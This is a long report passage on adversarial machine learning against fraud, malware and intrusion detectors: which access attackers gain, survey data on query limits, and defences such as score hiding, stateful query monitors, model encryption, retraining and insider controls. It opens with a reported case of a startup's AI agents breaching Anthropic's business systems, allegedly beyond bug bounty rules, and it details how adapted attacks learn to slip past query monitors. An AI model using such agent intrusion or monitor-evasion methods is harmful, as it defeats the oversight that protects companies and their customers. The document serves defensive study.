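To copy a detector, a thief has to get into the company and then find the systems that hold the model. An October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, shows how far the first step can be from the second. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

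Agents from the AI startup Cathedral reached Anthropic's meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and seen some customers' contact and account details. It said Cathedral had not reached its AI systems' code, model parameters or customers' conversations with Claude.

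Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The 12 hours therefore probably cover only the route that worked. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

Cathedral argues that the intrusion shows ordinary weaknesses in business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the rules of the bug bounty programme, and not fully disclosing what it did. Stamos, who had by then moved to the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's invitation. He considered the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, 凤凰网 reports.

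Anthropic's model parameters are far more valuable than those of a typical fraud model, so the company has more reason to isolate them. A bank's fraud model might be easier to reach from the office network. Even if it were not, an intruder who could read the fraud team's messages might learn which features the model uses or when the bank plans to retrain it. That would be grey-box access, which added little to the amount thieves stole in most of the bank experiments.

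### What the victims and the criminals leave out

The table lists the information about detectors that attackers are known or claimed to have obtained in each case, and any evasion that followed.

| Case | Information about a detector | Known evasion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2015 | Some details of detection technology | None reported |
| Fxmsp, 2019 | Source code, including AI code, according to the group | None reported |
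| Black Basta | Feedback from at least four vendors' products | Attacks followed, but the effect of the tests is unknown |
| Cortex XDR test, 2024 | Feedback from older versions | None; the bypass failed |
| Scan4you | Feedback from many antivirus products | Major thefts with tested malware |
| AVCheck, seized in 2025 | Feedback from antivirus products | Links to ransomware groups, but no count of evasions |
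| CrowdStrike, 2025 | None known | None reported |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Customers' transaction histories | None reported; the criminals deceived customers |
| Equity Bank, 2025 | None known | Fraud with a stolen login, with no reported role for a detector |

Feedback is the only kind of information that attackers clearly obtained and used. The table is a poor guide to how often they steal anything else, partly because victims choose what to disclose. Uren could not recall another security company describing the range of attacks it faces in as much detail as SentinelOne did, and he is sure that every major competitor faces similar attacks. He discloses that SentinelOne sponsors the podcast company he works with.

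Victims may not know what they have lost. According to Dark Reading, Duqu 2.0 ran only in a computer's memory and deleted its traces from the hard drive. This makes it harder to establish what the intruders read. Criminals who sell stolen data, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize break-ins, because a famous victim raises the price. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters presented an insider's screenshots as proof of a break-in that CrowdStrike says never happened.

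Failed attempts are also more likely to become public than successful ones. Unit 42 learned about the tests on Cortex XDR because the criminals had left their machines connected to the victim's network. A group that isolated its machines would have left nothing to find. Successful evasion is harder to trace to stolen knowledge, because the detector raises no alarm. In card fraud, the cardholder may report the payment weeks later, but it looks the same whether the thief had a copy of the model or was lucky. To tell the difference, investigators would have to find the copy, or records of the thief's tests on it, and match them to the payments that passed.

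## Surveys and estimates of how often attackers have access

Known incidents are too few and too poorly documented to show how often attackers can query a detector or see inside it. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and co-authors combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Other researchers have asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can access, or judged how hard each kind of access would be to get.

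### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, recruited between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities. Each respondent described one project and answered questions about whether a third party could reach its training data, send it inputs, see its outputs or obtain the model.

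| What a third party could reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and their outputs, but nothing else | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries, but not the outputs | 7.4% |
| Training data, queries and outputs, but not the model | 2.6% |
| The model, queries and outputs, but not the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Rarer combinations | About 3% |
| Unknown, because at least one answer was missing | 25.1% |

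Of the roughly 200 people who answered all four questions, about 52% let outsiders at least send queries and see the outputs, and about a third gave them no access.

Grosse and colleagues define the conditions for white-box evasion as access to the model and the ability to send it inputs. These conditions held in 4.1% of cases, while those for black-box evasion held in 34.6%. The 4.1% represents only 11 people, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be from 2% to 7%.

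The question about queries is also hard to answer for a detector. Anyone with a card can send a payment through a bank's fraud model, though no outsider can call the model directly, so a member of the fraud team might have answered yes or no. The 7.4% of respondents who accept inputs without showing the outputs most resemble the operators of a network detector that sends its alerts only to an administrator.

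### Query limits in papers and in companies

An attacker who can query a model may still not get enough queries to carry out an attack. Grosse and colleagues compared the query limits that survey respondents reported with the number of queries that published attacks needed. They took the attack figures from existing reviews of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on copying a model.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Copying papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
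|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | About 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | About 15.5% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most companies that allowed queries set either a very low limit or no limit, while most evasion papers assumed a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker.

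The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works against a company that allows 5,000. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is enough for 10 of the 11 evasion attacks. Grosse and colleagues make a similar calculation for attacks that copy a model.

Some attacks on detectors also need few queries. *Raze to the ground* (2023) reports that 30 queries were enough to defeat leading phishing-page detectors. Yang and colleagues' attack on commercial antivirus products took about 67 queries per file. A limit of just under 100 queries would not stop either attack on a single page or file, though it would make a large campaign harder.

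### Training data and third-party models

Third parties had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases and had access in 6.6%. In 4.7% of cases, a third party could both access the training data and send inputs to the finished model, both of which a backdoor attack needs.

Outsiders can influence training data even when it is closed. Among respondents whose training data was closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and about 17% took more than half of it from them. A bank would probably also call its training data closed, even though undetected frauds enter it labelled as legitimate payments.

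In most of the poisoning and backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents had a share of public data in that range. Some of the attacks on malware detectors described earlier needed to alter 1% or less.

Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% used no third-party models. A company that fine-tunes a public model has to trust whoever trained the original. It also gives outsiders a form of grey-box access, even if it keeps its own version secret, because they can download the original architecture and parameters.

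### What the survey leaves out

These figures cover access that companies grant and exclude stolen access. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could report only the channels they knew about, and that the real threat may be greater. Their questionnaire covered access within a company, by employees and clients, separately from access by third parties, but the published results cover only third parties. A model counted as closed could therefore be accessible to every engineer in the company and to anyone with an engineer's password.

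Few respondents worked in the industries that rely most on detectors. About 37 (13.7%) worked at cybersecurity companies and about 13 (4.8%) in finance and insurance. Grosse and colleagues did not analyse access by industry, and even those in cybersecurity may have described models that were not detectors.

The survey also cannot show how often outsiders know a model's features. Grosse and colleagues asked how secret the encoding of the inputs was, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and were unusable. They had planned to ask whether companies withhold confidence scores but dropped the question after testing the questionnaire, so "outputs" in the results can mean a score or only a label. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to copy the model.

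People may also underestimate the access they have granted. In a 2021 study cited by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they examined did not protect their models at all. Most of these models were probably not detectors, and the samples are very different, so the 41% is not directly comparable with the 4.1%. But a developer who ships a model inside an app may not think of this as giving it to third parties, just as Cylance presumably did not when it installed an encrypted model on its customers' computers.

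### What practitioners worried about

Earlier researchers asked companies about their concerns rather than about attackers' access. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity and two banks. At smaller organisations, one person sometimes did both jobs.

Ten organisations said poisoning would hurt them most, six said model theft, and two said adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high because of the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Twenty-two of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff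 to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

These answers may reflect low risk or low awareness. Many of the analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already protected their models, which suggests that low awareness was at least part of the reason.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) also studies perceptions, with two user studies that compare how people in industry and academia see these attacks. It proposes teaching the subject through hacking exercises, but does not update the 2023 figures on access.

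### A ranking for network intrusion detectors

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues estimated how realistic different attackers are by considering where companies keep the parts of a network detector and who can access them.

| What the attacker has | How realistic |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of some features, with no feedback and no access to the training data | Most realistic; needs only average skill and little money |
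| Unlimited feedback from a purchased copy of a commercial detector | Feasible for a skilled and highly motivated attacker |
| The model, training data or complete feature list of a detector built in-house | Unrealistic |
| The model or training data of a commercial detector | Among the least realistic |
| The ability to change the computed features directly | Among the least realistic |

Attackers are likely to know some of the features a network detector uses. These detectors all analyse similar traffic, so an expert can guess that the length of a connection or the number of bytes sent will matter. But the model itself typically sits on a machine that only a few administrators can access.

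An attacker at the top of this ranking can still reduce detection considerably. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) in which the attacker knew some of the features, got no feedback and changed real traffic. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. In another experiment they discuss, an attacker with feedback evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries.

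### Whether an attacker who controls the detector needs evasion

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues exclude attackers who can modify the detector, arguing that anyone who has taken it over can achieve their goals more directly and reliably than by disguising traffic. SentinelOne's account of criminals using a stolen console login to suppress alerts is consistent with this argument.

An attacker can copy a model without controlling the live detector. An intruder who finds a copy in a backup, a code repository or an engineer's files gains white-box access but cannot switch the detector off, so they still have a reason to evade it. At one point, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues blur the difference between knowing a model and controlling it. They define power over the detection model as knowledge of it, but then call this power unrealistic for commercial products because the attacker would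 have to modify the detector.

An attacker who controls the detector might still prefer evasion to stay unnoticed. Administrators may notice that a detector has stopped raising alerts or that someone has added an exception for one address, whereas an evasive input looks like any other input that passed. A copied model also stays useful after the company removes the intruder, until retraining makes the copy outdated. These advantages matter most to a spy who wants to stay for months, while a ransomware group that expects to finish within hours has little reason to do the extra work.

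The argument is weakest for a break-in at a vendor. An intruder who copies a vendor's model does not control the detectors at its customers unless they can also tamper with updates. Without that ability, they would have to evade the detectors, and one copy of the model could help them do so at every customer. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues consider such a break-in unlikely, though intruders have spent months inside Kaspersky's network.

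Some attackers can obtain models without breaking in. In 2026, Chester extracted seven models from Cortex XDR using only a copy of the product. The low ranking of commercial models therefore looks outdated for products that run on customers' computers, although it may still hold for network detectors whose models stay on the vendor's servers.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues in universities and industry, argues more broadly that real attackers differ from the ones researchers usually study, in that they guess, use simple tricks and choose the working method that needs the fewest resources. In August 2022, the team searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

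They then examined a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022, among pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been altered to fool the detector. The changes were mostly crude:

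- 25 pages altered the style of the company's name
- 23 blurred the logo
- 20 cropped parts of the image
- 16 left out the company's name

Some pages used several of these tricks. Phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Contests gave similar results. In a 2021 competition, participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned scores. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The three teams with the fewest queries relied on their knowledge of web pages, while the fourth probably automated its attack. The team that used 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12, a month before the winners. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack, because it leaves out time and expertise. In a malware contest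 the year before, the winner evaded every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

They also contrast these attackers with those in the 88 research papers they reviewed. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% tested attacks on images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

The evidence that attackers use simple methods is convincing, but the evidence that they never use gradients is weaker. The researchers looked only at pages that the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed a computed attack that made the detector confident a page was legitimate. They also couldn't tell from a blurred logo how the phisher chose the blur. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain without asking the attackers. In their slides for a February 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real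 attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The evidence also doesn't show what attackers would do with a stolen model. The phishers in the study could see the detector's verdicts only by subscribing to the product and waiting for their pages to appear on a blocklist, so they could compute gradients only on a surrogate. But attackers with white-box access don't necessarily need gradients, so a company whose model leaks is not safe just because criminals don't compute them. The Skylight Cyber researchers had Cylance's complete model and defeated it without a gradient. Nasr and colleagues did use gradients against the model in Gmail, but they note that an attacker could test random changes instead.

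### The case for testing against the worst case

Researchers who assume white-box access reply that this assumption gives an upper bound on the damage, and that a company cannot count on keeping its detector secret. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Defences that work only against weak attacks have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven. Those seven made the gradient less useful to standard attacks but left the underlying weakness in place. The paper concludes that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

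An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues accepted designing a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but thought it unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because attackers do not know what that defence is. The researchers agreed that resistance to a fully informed attacker would be better. They objected to journals and conferences rejecting a defence merely because it assumes a less informed attacker, if that attacker is the likely one.

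Much of the disagreement is about cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different files with no obvious common mark, not computing an evasive file. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, replied that research on such attacks still raises the cost for attackers and shows that models do not learn what their makers expect. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point out that Berlin had mass attacks in mind, while researchers often study attackers who try to stay hidden. An attack that a vendor would block after a few hours of mass use could still work once against one bank.

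Defences also cost money and reduce accuracy even if nobody attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit for network intrusion detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even less practical against detectors that keep changing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the strongest training on altered images also made the detector miss more ordinary malware. A company that used such training to stop an unlikely attacker would let through more of the malware it meets every day.

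Because of these costs, companies have good reason not to adopt every defence, but less reason to skip testing. A company that built its own detector already has white-box access, so it can test fairly cheaply what a thief with a copy could do, then decide whether the likely damage justifies a defence. A company that bought its detector usually has to ask the vendor to run the test.

Estimates of the likelihood also need updating as attacks become easier. In 2022, Berlin could assume that criminals would need a lot of engineering to produce varied, working malware. By 2026, language models could do much of this kind of work, as tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Chester showed.

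## Tests of measures that limit what attackers learn

Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key needs to stay secret, suits cryptography because a key is random and easy to replace. Knowing how the encryption works reveals nothing about the key, and the owner can replace a leaked key with an unrelated one.

A detector has no exact counterpart to a cryptographic key. Its parameters are the obvious thing to keep secret, but they are learned from training data rather than chosen at random, so an attacker with similar data can estimate them. If they leak, the company can retrain the detector, but a new one trained on much the same payments will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

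A company can get part of the benefit of a key by adding secret randomness, as Google did when it scrambled the bytes that Magika reads in Gmail, or by changing the detector often enough that stolen knowledge goes out of date. Most other measures only make the detector harder to learn about, and some stop working once an attacker knows about them.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Returning labels instead of scores slows attackers but does not stop them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran five label-only attacks on an image classifier. The median number of queries ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack. The first label-only attack, published several years earlier, needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably.

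Between 50% and 84% of these queries received the label the attacker was trying to avoid. In a security system, such flagged queries get an account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate an attack's cost as a basic cost for every query plus an extra cost for each flagged one. Suppose a query costs €0.01 and each flagged one costs another €20 for a new account. The cheapest attack, with 328 queries of which 244 were flagged, would then cost about €4,883, nearly all of it for the flagged queries.

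They also redesigned the attacks to approach the boundary from the safe side, as the thief in the worked example could by raising payments in steps of €250. This cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One redesigned attack evaded a commercial filter for explicit images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. But the stealthier attacks needed more queries overall, and one of them made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as before. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), such stealth requires millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

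A company should therefore limit both total queries and flagged queries, because attackers who reduce one usually increase the other. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. These conclusions come from counting the queries that attacks on image classifiers need. None of the three papers tested a limit on a working fraud or malware detector.

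Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend making access harder to get, for example by requiring a credit card at sign-up. They base this recommendation on past cases and did not test it.

If a detector has to return scores, the company can falsify them. Random noise is a weak defence, since an attacker can average many answers to the same query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes distorting the scores so that they consistently point the attacker in a wrong direction, which averaging does not correct. The defence withstood two attacks adapted to it, though the researchers say their evidence does not prove that the consistent error is the reason. It does not cover attackers who use only labels,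 and honest users of the scores, such as merchants who set their own thresholds, might get wrong numbers.

None of these measures affects an attacker who has a copy of the detector, tests on a purchased product or relies on a surrogate trained without queries. Query limits also do little against attacks that need only a few dozen queries.

### Monitors that look for similar queries

An attacker searching for an evasive input usually sends many slightly different versions of it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first monitor that looks for this pattern. It stores each account's recent queries and calculates the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones. If that distance is too small, the service provider closes the account. A separate neural network measures the distance, so that a shifted or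 rotated picture still counts as similar to the original. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

Two existing label-only attacks still succeeded every time, but only after the monitor had detected them 288 and 6,377 times on average. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries, their most effective version succeeded 76% of the time, with 13,400 queries and 97 detections, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts to produce one altered image.

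*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this monitor for clearing its memory after each detection, which lets an attacker with many accounts continue. It proposed another monitor, also called Blacklight, that compares short fingerprints of queries across all accounts and rejects queries that are too similar. This monitor stopped every standard attack in the paper's own tests.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can learn how to avoid such monitors from the monitors' own rejections. A rejection means that two queries were too similar, so the attacker uses rejections to estimate how far apart queries have to be, then spaces the rest of the search accordingly. The monitor runs throughout, and the attacker does not need to know in advance which monitor is in use.

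For each monitor, the table compares the best existing attack, including disguised attacks, with the best adapted attack. Each cell gives the success rate over 100 attempts, with the average number of queries in successful attempts in brackets. CelebA-HQ is a collection of face images, and PIHA and IIoT-SDA are two other monitors.

| Monitor and data | Best existing attack | Best adapted attack | Best adapted attack using only labels |
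|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 33% (2) | 99% (1,540) | 98% (1,294) |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 25% (2) | 100% (10,551) | 93% (1,006) |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | 14% (2) | 100% (7,719) | 98% (167) |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 35% (2) | 99% (191) | 95% (1,384) |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% (3) | 100% (1,892) | 100% (1,892) |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 39% (7,894) | 100% (175) | 100% (175) |
| IIoT-SDA, industrial malware | 91% (210) | 100% (615) | 100% (675) |

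Attackers still beat every monitor when scores were withheld. Even before attackers adapted to the malware monitor, one standard attack beat it 91% of the time. That test altered a matrix made from each program's code (its feature space), not the program itself, so it does not show that the altered malware would run. Several existing attacks also succeeded after only two or three queries, before a monitor had much to compare.

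Commercial image services charge about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the monitors added at most about $18 to the cost of an attack. Feng and colleagues tried to repair Blacklight by making it stricter. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Even with Blacklight and PIHA running together, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how much a broad class of monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms.

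By then, Feng and colleagues could beat the 2019 monitor with newer attacks that needed only two or three accounts instead of 97. This is partly because the newer attacks had an easier goal. They could cause any error, while Chen and colleagues' attackers had to produce a particular wrong label. For a detector with two labels, however, the two goals are the same.

Chen and colleagues had foreseen that closing an account gives the attacker information, and suggested closing accounts only when the number of queries reaches certain fixed values. They calculated that this would let an attacker make at most 10% more queries while revealing less about which query triggered the alarm. Banks do something similar when they let a suspicious payment through and investigate later, but the delay costs them money if the payment is fraudulent.

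*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomised label-only attack that evades Blacklight, which caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tried to repair the approach by adding a secret random number before comparing images, which makes it harder for attackers to work out what counts as similar. Their monitor then checks whether the scores in a series of similar queries follow a trend, as they do when each query builds on the last answer.

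On ImageNet, the new monitor detected 100% of attack queries, to the nearest percent, and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary ones. Blacklight with its default settings detected 91% and wrongly flagged 42%. Lee and colleagues had included 2,000 nearly identical camera frames among the ordinary images, and these caused most of Blacklight's false alarms, so the gap in false alarms would be smaller on more varied images. They report that Feng and colleagues' method could avoid the new monitor only by adding so much noise that the attack failed. But the monitor examines only series of at least 15 similar queries, and it took 45 queries on average to detect an attack on ImageNet, so a faster attack could finish before it is detected.

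Most of these tests used images. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) found that earlier monitors worked much less well for malware, because attackers alter programs differently from images. Their own monitor, which combines several warning signs, cut the evasion rate of query attacks on Android and Windows detectors by more than 80%. Payments might be even harder to monitor, because a customer who pays the same rent every month also produces a series of similar queries.

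Monitors can check only the queries that reach them, so they miss attackers who use a stolen copy or a surrogate, and criminals who test malware on products disconnected from the vendor. They may also miss a thief who does not mind which fraud succeeds. Chen and colleagues note that a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one in 13 unrelated images, so an attacker who will accept any mistake does not need to send similar images.

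### Protecting the model itself

Encryption does not reliably protect a model on a customer's device, as the Cylance case showed. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often it fails. The study examined 46,753 popular Android apps from the United States and China and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models, including some malware detectors. As mentioned earlier, 41% of the apps with models left them unprotected.

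To test whether encryption protected the models, the researchers ran the apps on their own phones and searched memory for the decrypted models. They report success with 66% of the protected apps. This probably means 66% of the apps they ran, because the 18 different models they recovered appear in 347 of the 866 apps with encryption, or about 40%. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, but this did not help. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a skilled attacker could have recovered more.

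Encrypting the model on the device stops people who only unpack the app, but not someone who can run the app and read its memory. Keeping the model on the company's server prevents attackers from reading it this way, but the app then needs a network connection and the company has new queries to monitor.

Companies usually keep their models in a registry, which stores each version and controls who can download it. They can log every download and raise an alarm if, say, an account that normally downloads one model a month suddenly copies all of them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised registries and insider access to model files among the threats that companies should monitor. The paper covers applications built on language models and doesn't measure how many thefts monitoring would catch. An alarm comes too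 late if the thief already has the file, and it is unlikely to go off for an engineer whose job includes downloading models, or for a thief who finds a copy in a backup.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights (a model's trained parameters). RAND wrote them for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but they also help a bank decide which attackers to keep out.

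| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level does little to stop the attackers in the rows below it. Level 3 seems right for a fraud detector, because organised criminals and dishonest employees have the most to gain from a copy. A security vendor that faces the same attackers as Kaspersky would need level 4 or 5. The levels are recommendations based on judgement, and RAND did not test them by trying to steal models from companies that meet them. A company could also protect its parameters perfectly and still reveal its features in a shared document.

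Raff and colleagues think most companies should spend money on measures like these before they train a detector to resist a fully informed attacker. They compare the errors that such training prevents with the ordinary errors it adds. If all errors cost the same and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening a detector that is 95% accurate is worthwhile only if it stays at least 94.05% accurate, even if the training is free. But a missed fraud often costs much more than a false alarm. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as any other error, their formula allows accuracy to fall to about 86%.

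They make exceptions for models that ship to customers, such as Cylance's, and for companies that have already suffered a theft. In one of their cases, a misconfigured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data to the public. Hiding the model could no longer help, so the company had more reason to harden it.

### Retraining to make stolen knowledge outdated

elShehaby and Matrawy tested the effect of routine retraining in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which first appeared in 2023. They trained three intrusion detectors on a public collection of network traffic and retrained them daily for three days on a random sample of all the traffic so far. The attacker had white-box access on the first day and used that day's gradients throughout. None of the retraining data contained altered traffic.

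The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector caught under one of the three attacks tested. Before the attack, all three detectors caught nearly all malicious traffic.

| Detector | Attacker's knowledge is current | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 100% |

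Retraining once removed most of the attack's effect, at almost no extra cost to a company that retrains anyway. But it is hard to explain why the support vector machine recovered completely. Its new training data overlapped with the old, so its weights should have stayed similar enough for the attack to keep some effect.

The attacker in the intrusion experiment also did not try to allow for the retraining. In the tests on Magika, attackers largely overcame retraining by training many surrogates. The intrusion experiment altered only computed features and used one dataset. Ordinary updates to commercial antivirus products gave much less protection in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

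Retraining does not hinder attackers with continuing access, since an insider can copy each new version. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to make little difference to attackers who change their traffic blindly, because they do not use the model's gradients.

Frequent retraining also gives outsiders more chances to poison the detector, a risk that the experiment excluded by using clean data. In the bank simulation of Paladini and colleagues, more frequent retraining helped the thief with white-box access against the neural network. The bank can reduce the risk by adding artificial frauds to the training set, as they did. It can also retrain often but leave out recent payments until customers have had time to report fraud, though the detector then learns about new kinds of fraud later. No experiment described here has measured both effects in the same detector, so the best retraining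 schedule is unknown.

### Insiders and suppliers

Someone who works on the detector may need the access that the other measures restrict. The usual solution is to divide that access and make every change traceable. For example, Raff and colleagues propose that the company digitally sign each training example together with its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the company can restore an earlier, intact version of the data.

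| Measure | What it can prevent | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties: nobody can both change labels and approve a new model | One employee poisoning the detector alone | Employees who work together; anyone who only copies data |
| Signed data and labels | Unnoticed changes after signing | An investigator who signs a wrong label; outsiders whose inputs arrive already altered |
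| Model provenance: a signed record of the data, code and people behind each model | Someone swapping the approved model for another | A supplier or engineer who plants a backdoor before approval |
| Independent retraining: a second team trains the model that goes into use | A backdoor added by the first team or a supplier during training | Anyone who poisoned the data that both teams use |

These measures are recommendations, and the effects listed in the table are inferred from how each measure works, not from experiments with dishonest employees. Independent retraining protects the company only if the company uses the second model. Comparing the two models may not expose a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect on ordinary inputs, and parameters differ slightly even between training runs that nobody has tampered with.

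Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the detector's decisions by hand, whatever the suspected attack. This catches the results of an insider's work, so it does not matter how the attacker learned about the detector. If investigators check 1,000 randomly chosen payments that the detector passed and find no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of passed payments are fraudulent. For a bank that passes a million payments a day, that could still mean nearly 3,000 frauds a day. The check also works only if investigators can recognise a fraud that the detector missed.
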